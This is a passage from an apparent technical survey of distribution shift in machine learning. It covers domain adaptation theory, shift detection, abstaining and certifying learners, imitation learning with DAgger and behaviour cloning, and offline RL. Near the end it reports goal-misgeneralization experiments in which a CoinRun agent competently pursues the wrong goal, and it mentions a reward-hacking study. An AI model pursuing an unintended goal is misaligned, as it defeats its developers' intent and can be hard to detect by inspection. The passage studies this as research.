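Covariate shift may no longer hold once a continuous score is turned into a yes-or-no verdict. In an example of Tasche's, a score follows $N(1.5,1)$ in sick patients and $N(0,1)$ in healthy ones, and 30 percent of training patients are sick. Deployment scores are higher, with a mean of 2.5. Averaging each new patient's exact risk gives the correct share of sick patients, 76 percent. If the hospital records only whether a score exceeds 1.31, the point at which sickness and health are equally likely in training,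 and applies the training risk of each group, it gets 63 percent. The estimate is too low because patients above the threshold tend to lie much further above it than they did in training. Label shift still holds after this kind of simplification.

Recording more variables can help if they carry information about a hidden cause. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulate several environments in which a hidden variable affects both the input and the outcome, and the hidden variable's average differs between environments. The outcome rises with the input inside each environment, but a regression on the input alone predicts that it falls. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs corrects this error, and adding a recorded variable that tracks the hidden one improves predictions further.

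Adding an input can also break covariate shift. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a flu classifier for several sites, with age, exposure to the virus and body temperature as possible inputs. Clinicians measure temperature at some sites, and patients report it at others. Suppose 20 percent of adults with a given exposure have flu at both kinds of site. If clinicians find a fever in 90 percent of flu cases and 5 percent of other patients, a patient with a recorded fever has an 82 percent chance of flu. If patients report a fever in 60 percent of flu cases and 20 percent of others, the chance is 43 percent. Leaving temperature out makes the chance 20 percent at both kinds of site and restores covariate shift. In the paper's simulation, a classifier with all three inputs lost accuracy as the sites grew more different,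 while one that used only age and exposure remained stable. Choosing the right inputs therefore requires knowing how the data arise, such as whether clinicians measure temperature or patients report it.

### Adaptation can fail even under covariate shift

Even if the developers knew that covariate shift held, they would know only how the labels of identical inputs are related, and no two photographs of skin are identical. The assumption alone allows two nearly identical photographs to have opposite labels.

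Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that receives labelled examples from $p_0$ and unlabelled inputs from $p^*$, and has to choose a classifier for $p^*$. They consider two further conditions, which both depend on a class $H$ of classifiers. One is that the two input distributions look alike to the class, so that

$$D=\sup_{f,f'\in H}\big|\,p_0(f\ne f')-p^*(f\ne f')\,\big|$$

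is small, where $p(f\ne f')$ is the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. The other is that a single classifier does well on both distributions, so that

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in H}\big[R_{p_0}(f)+R_{p^*}(f)\big]$$

is small, where $R$ is the error rate.

Together, these two conditions are enough, whether or not covariate shift holds. Let $f'$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. Then for any $f$ in the class,

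$$\begin{aligned}R_{p^*}(f)&\le R_{p^*}(f')+p^*(f\ne f')\\&\le R_{p^*}(f')+p_0(f\ne f')+D\\&\le R_{p^*}(f')+R_{p_0}(f')+R_{p_0}(f)+D\;=\;R_{p_0}(f)+\lambda+D\end{aligned}$$

Unlabelled data can provide an estimate of $D$. But $\lambda$ involves the deployment labels, so it is as untestable as covariate shift.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. In an example for large $\lambda$, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000, and $H$ contains threshold classifiers, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The training inputs are the odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even numbers. Every interval contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even numbers, so $D$ is at most 0.001. Since no number occurs in both sets, covariate shift holds whatever labels the even numbers have.

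The even numbers could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the learner's data would be the same in both cases. Each prediction it makes for an even number is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100 percent, and at least one of them is 50 percent or more. The general theorem covers any class that is defined on an infinite set of inputs and has a finite VC dimension, which measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. For every learner and every sample size, some labelling rule makes the error at least one half with probability at least one half.

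The companion theorem shows that covariate shift with a small $\lambda$ is also not enough. Its proof confines the alternating points to a narrow range that contains all the deployment inputs and few of the training inputs. In each of the two worlds, a different threshold then fits both the training and deployment data well, so $\lambda$ is small, but the data available to the learner do not determine which threshold to use. The theorem applies to classes that behave like thresholds on some part of the input space, including linear classifiers.

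The example violates the support condition for importance weighting because odd and even numbers do not overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving each even number a tiny probability in training removes the violation without removing the difficulty. A large enough labelled sample would eventually reveal the even numbers' labels, but the smaller their training probability, the larger that sample must be. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, proves that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, and even if a small known class contains the true rule. It also shows that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, and the labelled sample can be of ordinary size. Unlabelled data provably helps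 in those settings, provided that other assumptions tie the labels of different inputs together. The regression guarantees for importance weighting do this by assuming that the true function is smooth.

### Detecting a change without knowing its effect

Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed. Developers commonly test for this by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, as they do when estimating importance weights, and checking whether it beats chance on held-out examples. If it does, $p(x)$ has changed, but the deployed model's accuracy may have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

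Ben-David and colleagues give two examples in which the inputs change in the same way but the labels differ. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The best threshold classifier predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above, and misclassifies 10 percent of the training distribution. At deployment, all inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. If covariate shift holds, they all have the label 1, so the original classifier is always wrong and a reweighted one is always right. If the labels in that range have changed to 0, the reverse is true. A developer without labels cannot tell which case applies, and so cannot know whether reweighting will correct the model's errors or introduce them.

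Even when covariate shift holds, the direction of the shift matters. The skin classifier's error rate nearly tripled when ordinary-looking spots became the majority. The opposite shift would have cut it by as much, and a test for changed inputs would have detected both shifts equally easily. With large samples, such a test also detects changes that don't matter. If the share of spots on the left side of the body goes from 50 to 52 percent, two samples of 10,000 images will typically give a p-value of about 0.005, though the side has no bearing on the diagnosis. Conversely, the test can't detect a change in a laboratory's criteria, because the images stay the same.

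*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes monitoring "explanation shift" instead. The method calculates how much each input variable contributes to each prediction, and compares these contributions between training data and new data. If a model ignores the side of the body, a change in that variable causes no alarm. This makes the alarms more relevant to the model, but the contributions still depend only on the model and its inputs, so they would look the same at the two hospitals.

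### Learners that can abstain

The impossibility theorems concern learners that must label every input. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the classifier abstain and obtain a guarantee for any deployment distribution. They assume that a single rule, from a known class of VC dimension $v$, determines every label in both training and deployment.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ labelled training examples, $n$ unlabelled deployment inputs and a tolerance $\epsilon$. It outputs a classifier $f$ and a region $S$ of inputs on which to use $f$. At first, $S$ contains every input.

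1. Train $f$ to fit the labelled examples perfectly.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with $f$ on every training example and disagrees with it on as many as possible of the deployment inputs in $S$.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the deployment inputs, remove from $S$ every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the class consists of threshold classifiers, and the training inputs all lie below 0.5 and have the label 1. The true cut-off could be anywhere above 0.5. If $f$ has its cut-off at 1, a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 fits the training data equally well but disagrees with $f$ on every input between 0.5 and 1. Rejectron abstains on that range if many deployment inputs fall in it.

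The algorithm works because the true rule is itself a possible rival. It fits the training examples perfectly, so it agrees with $f$ on all of them. If $f$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the deployment inputs, all within $S$, the true rule would disagree with it that often, and the algorithm would not have stopped. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

$$p^*(f\text{ is wrong and }x\in S)\le 2\epsilon,\qquad p_0(x\notin S)\le\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8v\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

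The second inequality limits abstentions on the training distribution. No method could limit them in the same way at deployment, where every input may be unlike anything in training. But Rejectron's abstentions on familiar inputs, those with an importance weight of at most $\Lambda$, account for at most a fraction $\Lambda\epsilon$ of all deployment inputs.

These guarantees require a lot of data. A linear classifier with nine input variables has a VC dimension of 10. With $\delta$ at 5 percent and 100,000 examples of each kind, $\epsilon$ is 9.9 percent, so up to 20 percent of deployment inputs might get a wrong answer. Ten million examples of each kind lower that share to 2.3 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better in the worst case, where errors plus abstentions on familiar inputs shrink only as $\sqrt{v/n}$, compared with $v/n$ when nothing shifts.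 Cutting them to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as much data instead of ten times. Noise raises the limit further. If the best rule in the class errs on a share $\eta$ of inputs in both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5 percent when $\eta$ is 2 percent.

Rejectron's running time depends on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples. Rejectron calls it once to train $f$ and then once per round. Every round but the last removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the deployment inputs, so there are at most about $1/\epsilon$ rounds. To find a rival, the algorithm gives the deployment inputs in $S$ the opposite of $f$'s labels, adds $n+1$ copies of each training example with $f$'s own label, and passes the result to the subroutine. For many classes of classifiers,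 including linear ones in high dimensions, nobody knows a fast subroutine that works in every case.

Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee even covers an adversary who inspects $f$ before choosing the deployment inputs. A spammer, for example, can find one image that a filter misjudges and send thousands of near-copies. The group simulated this attack on classifiers for eight handwritten lowercase letters. Half of the test images were ordinary letters, and half were near-copies of one misread example of each letter. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without looking at deployment inputs, had an error rate of 77 percent on this test set. The group tested a simplified, single-round version of their own algorithm rather than the full one. It trained a second classifier to separate training images from test images, and abstained on those that clearly belonged to the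 test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and seldom abstained on ordinary letters. Both methods also worked when the added images were capital letters.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) showed that this kind of learning is equivalent to "reliable" learning, in which a classifier must almost never make one of the two kinds of mistake, such as a false alarm. Experts believe that reliable learning takes more than polynomial time even for some very simple classes, so this kind of learning probably does too. *Breaking a Classical Barrier for Classifying Arbitrary Test Examples* beats Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound, but only for learners in a model of quantum computation.

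### Learners that certify or decline

In a second line of work, the learner makes one decision about the whole deployment distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that takes labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either declines or returns a classifier with a certificate. If it returns a classifier, that classifier's deployment error is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner must also issue a certificate with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, which rules out a learner that always declines. It may decline after any shift, including a harmless one.

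Their most general method compares moments, which are averages of products of input variables, such as the mean of $x_1x_2$ or $x_1^2x_3$. The learner declines if any moment up to degree $k$ differs noticeably between training and deployment. Otherwise it fits the best polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close in training are also close at deployment. The same holds for a polynomial and the true labelling rule if one polynomial is never above the rule, another is never below it, and the average squared gap between these two is small. The number of moments rises steeply with the degree. With 100 input variables, there are 5,150 moments up to degree 2 and about 4.6 million up to degree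 4.

Klivans and colleagues can do better for linear classifiers. When the boundary passes through the origin, the training data determine it precisely enough to leave only a thin wedge of inputs in doubt. The learner counts the deployment inputs in the wedge and declines if there are too many. Other boundaries require combining the two methods. The table gives running times for $d$ input variables, where $O$ hides constant factors and $\tilde O$ also hides logarithmic ones.

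| True labelling rule | Distribution of training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Gaussian and similar shapes | polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ |
| Linear, fits both distributions perfectly | Gaussian | $d^{\,O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Linear, imperfect fit | Gaussian, or uniform over strings of ±1 | $d^{\,\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Intersection of $\ell$ linear rules | Gaussian, or uniform over strings of ±1 | $d^{\,\tilde O(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
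| Decision tree of size $s$ | uniform over strings of ±1 | $d^{\,O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |

Skin photographs follow none of these distributions, and the diagnosis is not a simple function of pixels, so these results are far from clinical use. Certification can also be much slower than ordinary learning. When the positive inputs form a convex region, known algorithms learn from Gaussian data in about $2^{\sqrt d}$ time at a fixed accuracy, but any certifying learner needs time exponential in $d$.

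A follow-up, *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), improves the algorithms for intersections of linear rules and proves lower bounds for algorithms that learn only from statistical averages. Klivans and colleagues also prove that any abstaining learner with the kind of guarantee Goldwasser and colleagues give yields a certifying learner. The certifying learner could, for instance, decline whenever the abstaining one would abstain on too many deployment inputs.

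The certificate, like Rejectron's guarantee, depends on the labelling rule staying the same. When no classifier in the class fits both distributions perfectly, the certified error grows from $\epsilon$ to $O(\lambda)+\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the same quantity as in the impossibility theorems. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. Suppose the inputs stay the same and every label flips. The learner detects no change in the inputs, so with high probability it must issue a certificate. Any classifier's error rates before and after the flip add to 1, so $\lambda=1$ and the certificate guarantees nothing about the error. The developers have no deployment labels, so they cannot tell that $\lambda$ is 1.

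### Estimating accuracy from agreement

It is possible to estimate accuracy without labels by making an assumption about a model's errors instead of about $p(y\mid x)$. One such method compares three classifiers for the same two diagnoses. It assumes that their errors are independent of one another and equally likely for both diagnoses. If classifier $i$ is right with probability $q_i$, let $a_i=2q_i-1$, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Code the answers as $+1$ and $-1$. The product of two classifiers' answers is then $+1$ when they agree and $-1$ when they disagree, and its average is

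$$E_{ij}=2\times(\text{agreement rate})-1=a_i\,a_j$$

Three pairs give three equations in three unknowns, with the solution

$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

and likewise for the others. Suppose the first classifier agrees with the second on 74 percent of the clinic's images and with the third on 70 percent, and the second and third agree on 65 percent. Then $E_{12}=0.48$, $E_{13}=0.40$ and $E_{23}=0.30$. This gives $a_1=0.8$, so the first classifier is right 90 percent of the time. The other two are right 80 and 75 percent of the time. The calculation doesn't use the training distribution, so it works however far the clinic's patients are from it.

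Reversing the signs of all three $a_i$ fits the agreement rates equally well, so the method also has to assume that the classifiers are mostly better than guessing. If every label flipped at deployment, the classifiers would agree as often as before, and the estimated accuracy would stay at 90 percent while the true accuracy fell to 10 percent.

Independent errors are a strong assumption too, especially for classifiers that learned from the same images. Suppose all three are wrong about the same 25 percent of patients, and each is also wrong about another 5 percent on its own. Each is right 70 percent of the time, but every pair agrees on 90 percent of patients, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 95 percent. A fourth classifier would provide a partial check, because six agreement rates would then have to fit four unknowns, but it could miss this failure. If it were also wrong about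 the same 25 percent and had its own 5 percent of errors, all six rates would again be 90 percent, which is what four independent classifiers with about 95 percent accuracy would produce.

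## When an agent's own actions change its inputs

An agent's actions help determine its next input, whereas the skin classifier's diagnoses do not affect which patients come to the clinic next. Suppose developers record a skilled driver and train a policy to choose the same steering for each camera image. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the training images show the road from there. The policy steers slightly worse than the driver and drifts towards the verge, where the camera captures views that are rare in the training set.

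A state $s$ is the agent's situation at one step. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits, averaged over the $T$ steps of a run, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. The training states come from $p_0=d_{\pi^*}$ and the deployment states from $p^*=d_\pi$. The correct label for a state is the action the expert would take there, which is the same in training and deployment. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, even though the road, the car and the camera are unchanged. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls it covariate shift.

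Importance weighting works poorly here because we don't know $d_\pi$ before training $\pi$, and every round of retraining changes it. Also, if the driver never went near the edge of the road, reweighting the recordings can't teach $\pi$ to steer back from it.

A change in the environment's dynamics is a different problem. On an icy road, the same steering angle moves the car differently, so an image that looks the same may call for a different action, which is a conditional shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing the two. A gap between an agent's training data and the data it later encounters can come from ordinary learning, so it is not evidence that the environment has changed.

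### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the average chance, over the states the expert visits, that the policy would choose a different action from the expert.

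Imagine that the expert drives while a computer records what the policy would have done. The chance of at least one disagreement during the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\epsilon$. Without any disagreement, the policy would have driven exactly the same run at the same cost. With one, the policy might leave the road and never get back, but the run cannot cost more than $T$. Therefore

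$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\cdot T\epsilon=J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be $T\epsilon=0.1$.

Some policies reach the bound. Suppose a policy goes wrong at the first step in 10 percent of runs and then stays off the road for all 100 steps, but makes no other mistakes on the expert's states. Its average error rate on those states is 0.1 percent, and it spends an average of 10 steps per run off the road, which equals the bound. If the same error rate is spread evenly over the steps, and the car still never recovers, the average is about 4.9 steps.

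A low error rate on held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe to run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can lead to observations that no demonstration contains. Success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot's mistakes produce.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

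Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting labels for those states. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of them.
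4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can also take some of the actions, with a probability that falls each round. This stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

The guarantee has two parts. The first concerns any policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on *its own* states. Suppose the policy drives the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the policy errs at that step. Let $u$ be the most that one such error can cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end adds up $T$ of these changes, so

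$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\epsilon$$

If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u=3$, the earlier example gives 0.3 instead of 10. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

The second part shows that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on the states that policy visits. Each round produces a policy and then tests it on the states it visits. A "no-regret" learner's average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If that best policy has an average loss of $\epsilon_N$ over all $N$ rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies must have a loss close to $\epsilon_N$ on the states it visits. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks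 do not generally have. $\epsilon_N$ may also be well above the error rate on the expert's states, because a single policy has to fit the states that all the earlier policies visited.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and seldom showed how to recover. DAgger collected one lap per round, about 1,000 images, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the ordinary imitator often got stuck against one. DAgger's policies also got stuck there in early rounds, but later ones learned from the expert's labels how to get free. DAgger's policies covered about 3,000 units in stages with an average length of 4,200 to 4,300 units.

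DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and can judge the right action without being in control. It also requires letting a half-trained policy act, which is harmless in a racing game that puts the kart back on the track, but not on a public road. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant called HG-DAgger, in which a person supervises the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble.

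### When recorded demonstrations are enough

Behaviour cloning is training on recorded demonstrations alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that its disadvantage is smaller than the $T^2$ bound suggests. The first factor of $T$ in the argument above, which they avoid, comes from converting the error rate per step into the chance of any error in a run. The second comes from treating an error as the loss of the whole run.

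They train with the logarithmic loss, which is also standard for language models and rewards a policy for giving high probability to the expert's actions. Multiplying these probabilities along a run gives the policy's part of the probability of the whole run, so training fits the distribution of entire runs. Each demonstration is one sample from it, whatever its length. Suppose the expert's choices involve no randomness and the expert's policy belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ from which the learner chooses. With $n$ demonstrations and probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

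$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible cost of a run. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R=T$, and a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. If the cost only records success or failure at the end, the length of the task drops out.

Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the policy class. Their result is more favourable for policies that use the same parameters at every step, as most learned policies do. If each step has its own rule, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can help. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the performance gap between cloned policies and the expert did not widen on longer tasks.

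The bound also assumes a well-specified model, and later work suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies agents that only partially observe the state of their environment, on tasks of 50 to 450 steps. Task length strongly affected the performance of behaviour cloning and had less effect on DAgger. The paper concludes that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. Importance weighting also matters most when the model family does not contain the true function. The Mario experiment is consistent with the paper's conclusion, since the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state and the imitator was a set of linear classifiers working from image features.

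Noise in the demonstrations also makes imitation harder. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that has access only to a corrupted version of the expert's policy. Learning from recordings can still succeed eventually, but its difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the task. With live feedback, the difficulty is guaranteed to grow at most polynomially with length, and in some cases it does not depend on length at all. This helps explain the success of on-policy distillation, a common way to train language models in which a student model generates text and a teacher model gives feedback on it.

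### Continuous actions

A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly at most steps, but one that outputs a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. Its chance of disagreeing with the expert is therefore close to 1 from the start, and the bounds above are of little use. Its performance then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If a deviation of one millimetre grows by 5 percent per step, it reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

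*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can compound even in systems that look safe. The proof assumes that disturbances die away exponentially quickly, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it, and that the expert's actions are a smooth, deterministic function of the state. For some such systems, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in operation that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error achievable on the expert's data.

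The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other system. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert badly. A policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states will destabilise one of the two systems, where small errors then grow exponentially. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's data, because it depends on the kind of policy the method produces, not on how the method trains it.

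This result need not hold for more complicated policies, such as those that use action chunking or diffusion. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In a simulation of a hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and that chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. But applying no control, or random control, eventually did better than every learned policy because the system was stable by itself.

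If the system is unstable without control, no method that relies only on expert recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. But even simple cloning works when the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both chunking and more varied demonstrations, and finds that they suit different conditions. These are worst-case results. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, but its imitators' errors did not grow exponentially.

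### Judging a new policy by old records

Developers often want to know how well a new policy would do before they let it act. Suppose a hospital has records of treatments that its doctors chose under an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A recorded run $\tau$ consists of states $s_1,s_2,\dots$ and actions $a_1,a_2,\dots$, and its importance weight is the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies:

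$$w(\tau)=\frac{p(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_1)\prod_t \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The unknown dynamics cancel if patients still respond to treatment as they did before. Multiplying each run's total reward by its weight and averaging the results then gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance. The dynamics do not cancel if developers train in a learned simulator instead. Wibowo and colleagues give the ratio for that case, which has a second factor at every step to account for the simulator's errors.

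The drawback is that the ratios multiply across steps. If the ratios at different steps are independent and each has a mean square of 1.1, the mean squared weight after 100 steps is $1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800$. A million recorded runs then give about as much information as 73 runs collected under the new policy. A mean square of 1.1 corresponds to a small change at each step. For example, it arises when the doctors chose equally often between two doses and the new policy chooses one of them 66 percent of the time.

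If the new policy always chooses the same dose, the mean squared weight doubles with each step. After 20 steps it is about a million, because only about one recorded run in a million follows the new policy throughout. Early rewards are easier to estimate than late ones, since a reward at step 10 depends only on the first ten actions. If the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.1 per step instead, it is only 2.6 at step 10. Hospitals rarely know how likely their doctors were to choose each treatment, so they need a model of past behaviour to calculate the weights.

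### Overrated actions

Offline reinforcement learning goes further and uses old records to find a better policy. Many methods estimate an action value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. For each recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

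where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The maximum covers all available actions, including those that the records do not contain.

Suppose the doctors gave doses of 1 to 4 units, and patients did better on higher doses within that range. A model might extrapolate the trend and assign the highest value to a dose of 10 units, although it would poison the patient. The new policy then chooses that dose because its estimated value is highest, and the data contain no outcomes at that dose to correct the estimate. The relation between dose and outcome has not changed, so this is covariate shift, but the new policy's actions lie outside the support of the training data.

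Random errors can cause overestimation even without a misleading trend. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. The training rule then passes this error back to earlier states, where it can accumulate. If taking the maximum adds 0.1 at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, the total overestimate approaches $0.99\times0.1/(1-0.99)=9.9$.

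An agent that keeps interacting with its environment can correct such errors, because it will try the overrated action and receive a low reward. An offline learner cannot test its estimates this way. Its search for high values also tends to select actions whose values the model overestimates. The resulting shift resembles the one a spammer causes by looking for images that a filter gets wrong, and differs from the shift at the skin clinic, where the classifier's mistakes are not what brings patients in. Many offline methods therefore penalise departures from recorded behaviour.

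### The lava and coin experiments

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested how agents handle a change in their environment's layout. They trained agents to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. An agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step. The bridge across the lava stayed in the same place throughout training, then moved up or down by one cell for the test. The shortest path in training ran right beside the lava, and the shift blocked it (DeepMind, 2017).

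Agents were trained for a million steps with each of two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C. On the shifted grid, they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 respectively, while a good policy would have scored about 40. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

The agents received the whole grid as input, including the lava, so this was covariate shift. The rule that lava is fatal stayed the same, but the agents had never trained on the shifted grids. For an agent that received only its own position, the same change would have been a conditional shift.

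In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of the grid to four language models from 2025 without explaining the goal. Average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5. In one run, GPT-5-mini's reasoning wrongly placed it in line with the gap, and it moved up towards the lava. These models had not trained on the original layout, so their scores reflect the difficulty of an unexplained puzzle more than the effect of distribution shift. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the task with reinforcement learning, and these succeeded.

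Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a failure in which the agent remained competent. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

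The reward rule was correct and never changed. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same rewards on every training level, so training did not single out the intended goal. The same problem arises with the even and odd numbers in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, where two rules fit all the training data but disagree at deployment. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that gets stuck, because it can use its abilities to reach very bad states.

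They also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different things. The "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow, gave high values to positions at the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. The "actor", which chooses the moves, simply went right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, even though this took it away from the position to which its critic gave the highest value. Inspecting a critic may therefore not reveal which goal an agent will pursue.

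More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, without any reweighting. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and found that the agent could find coins throughout it. In these experiments, including some examples that distinguished the two goals mattered more than getting their proportion right.

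*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports success without such examples. Its agent trained on levels with the coin always at the end, then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about rewards. It learned to go for the coin. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin is not always at the end, but not whether the reward comes from getting the coin or reaching the end, so a method of this kind needs some further assumption to decide.

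## Modelling inputs and labels together

Importance weighting assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed while the input distribution changes. A generative model can describe the joint distribution as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, which lets developers assume that $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed instead. Under this assumption, called label shift, classes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

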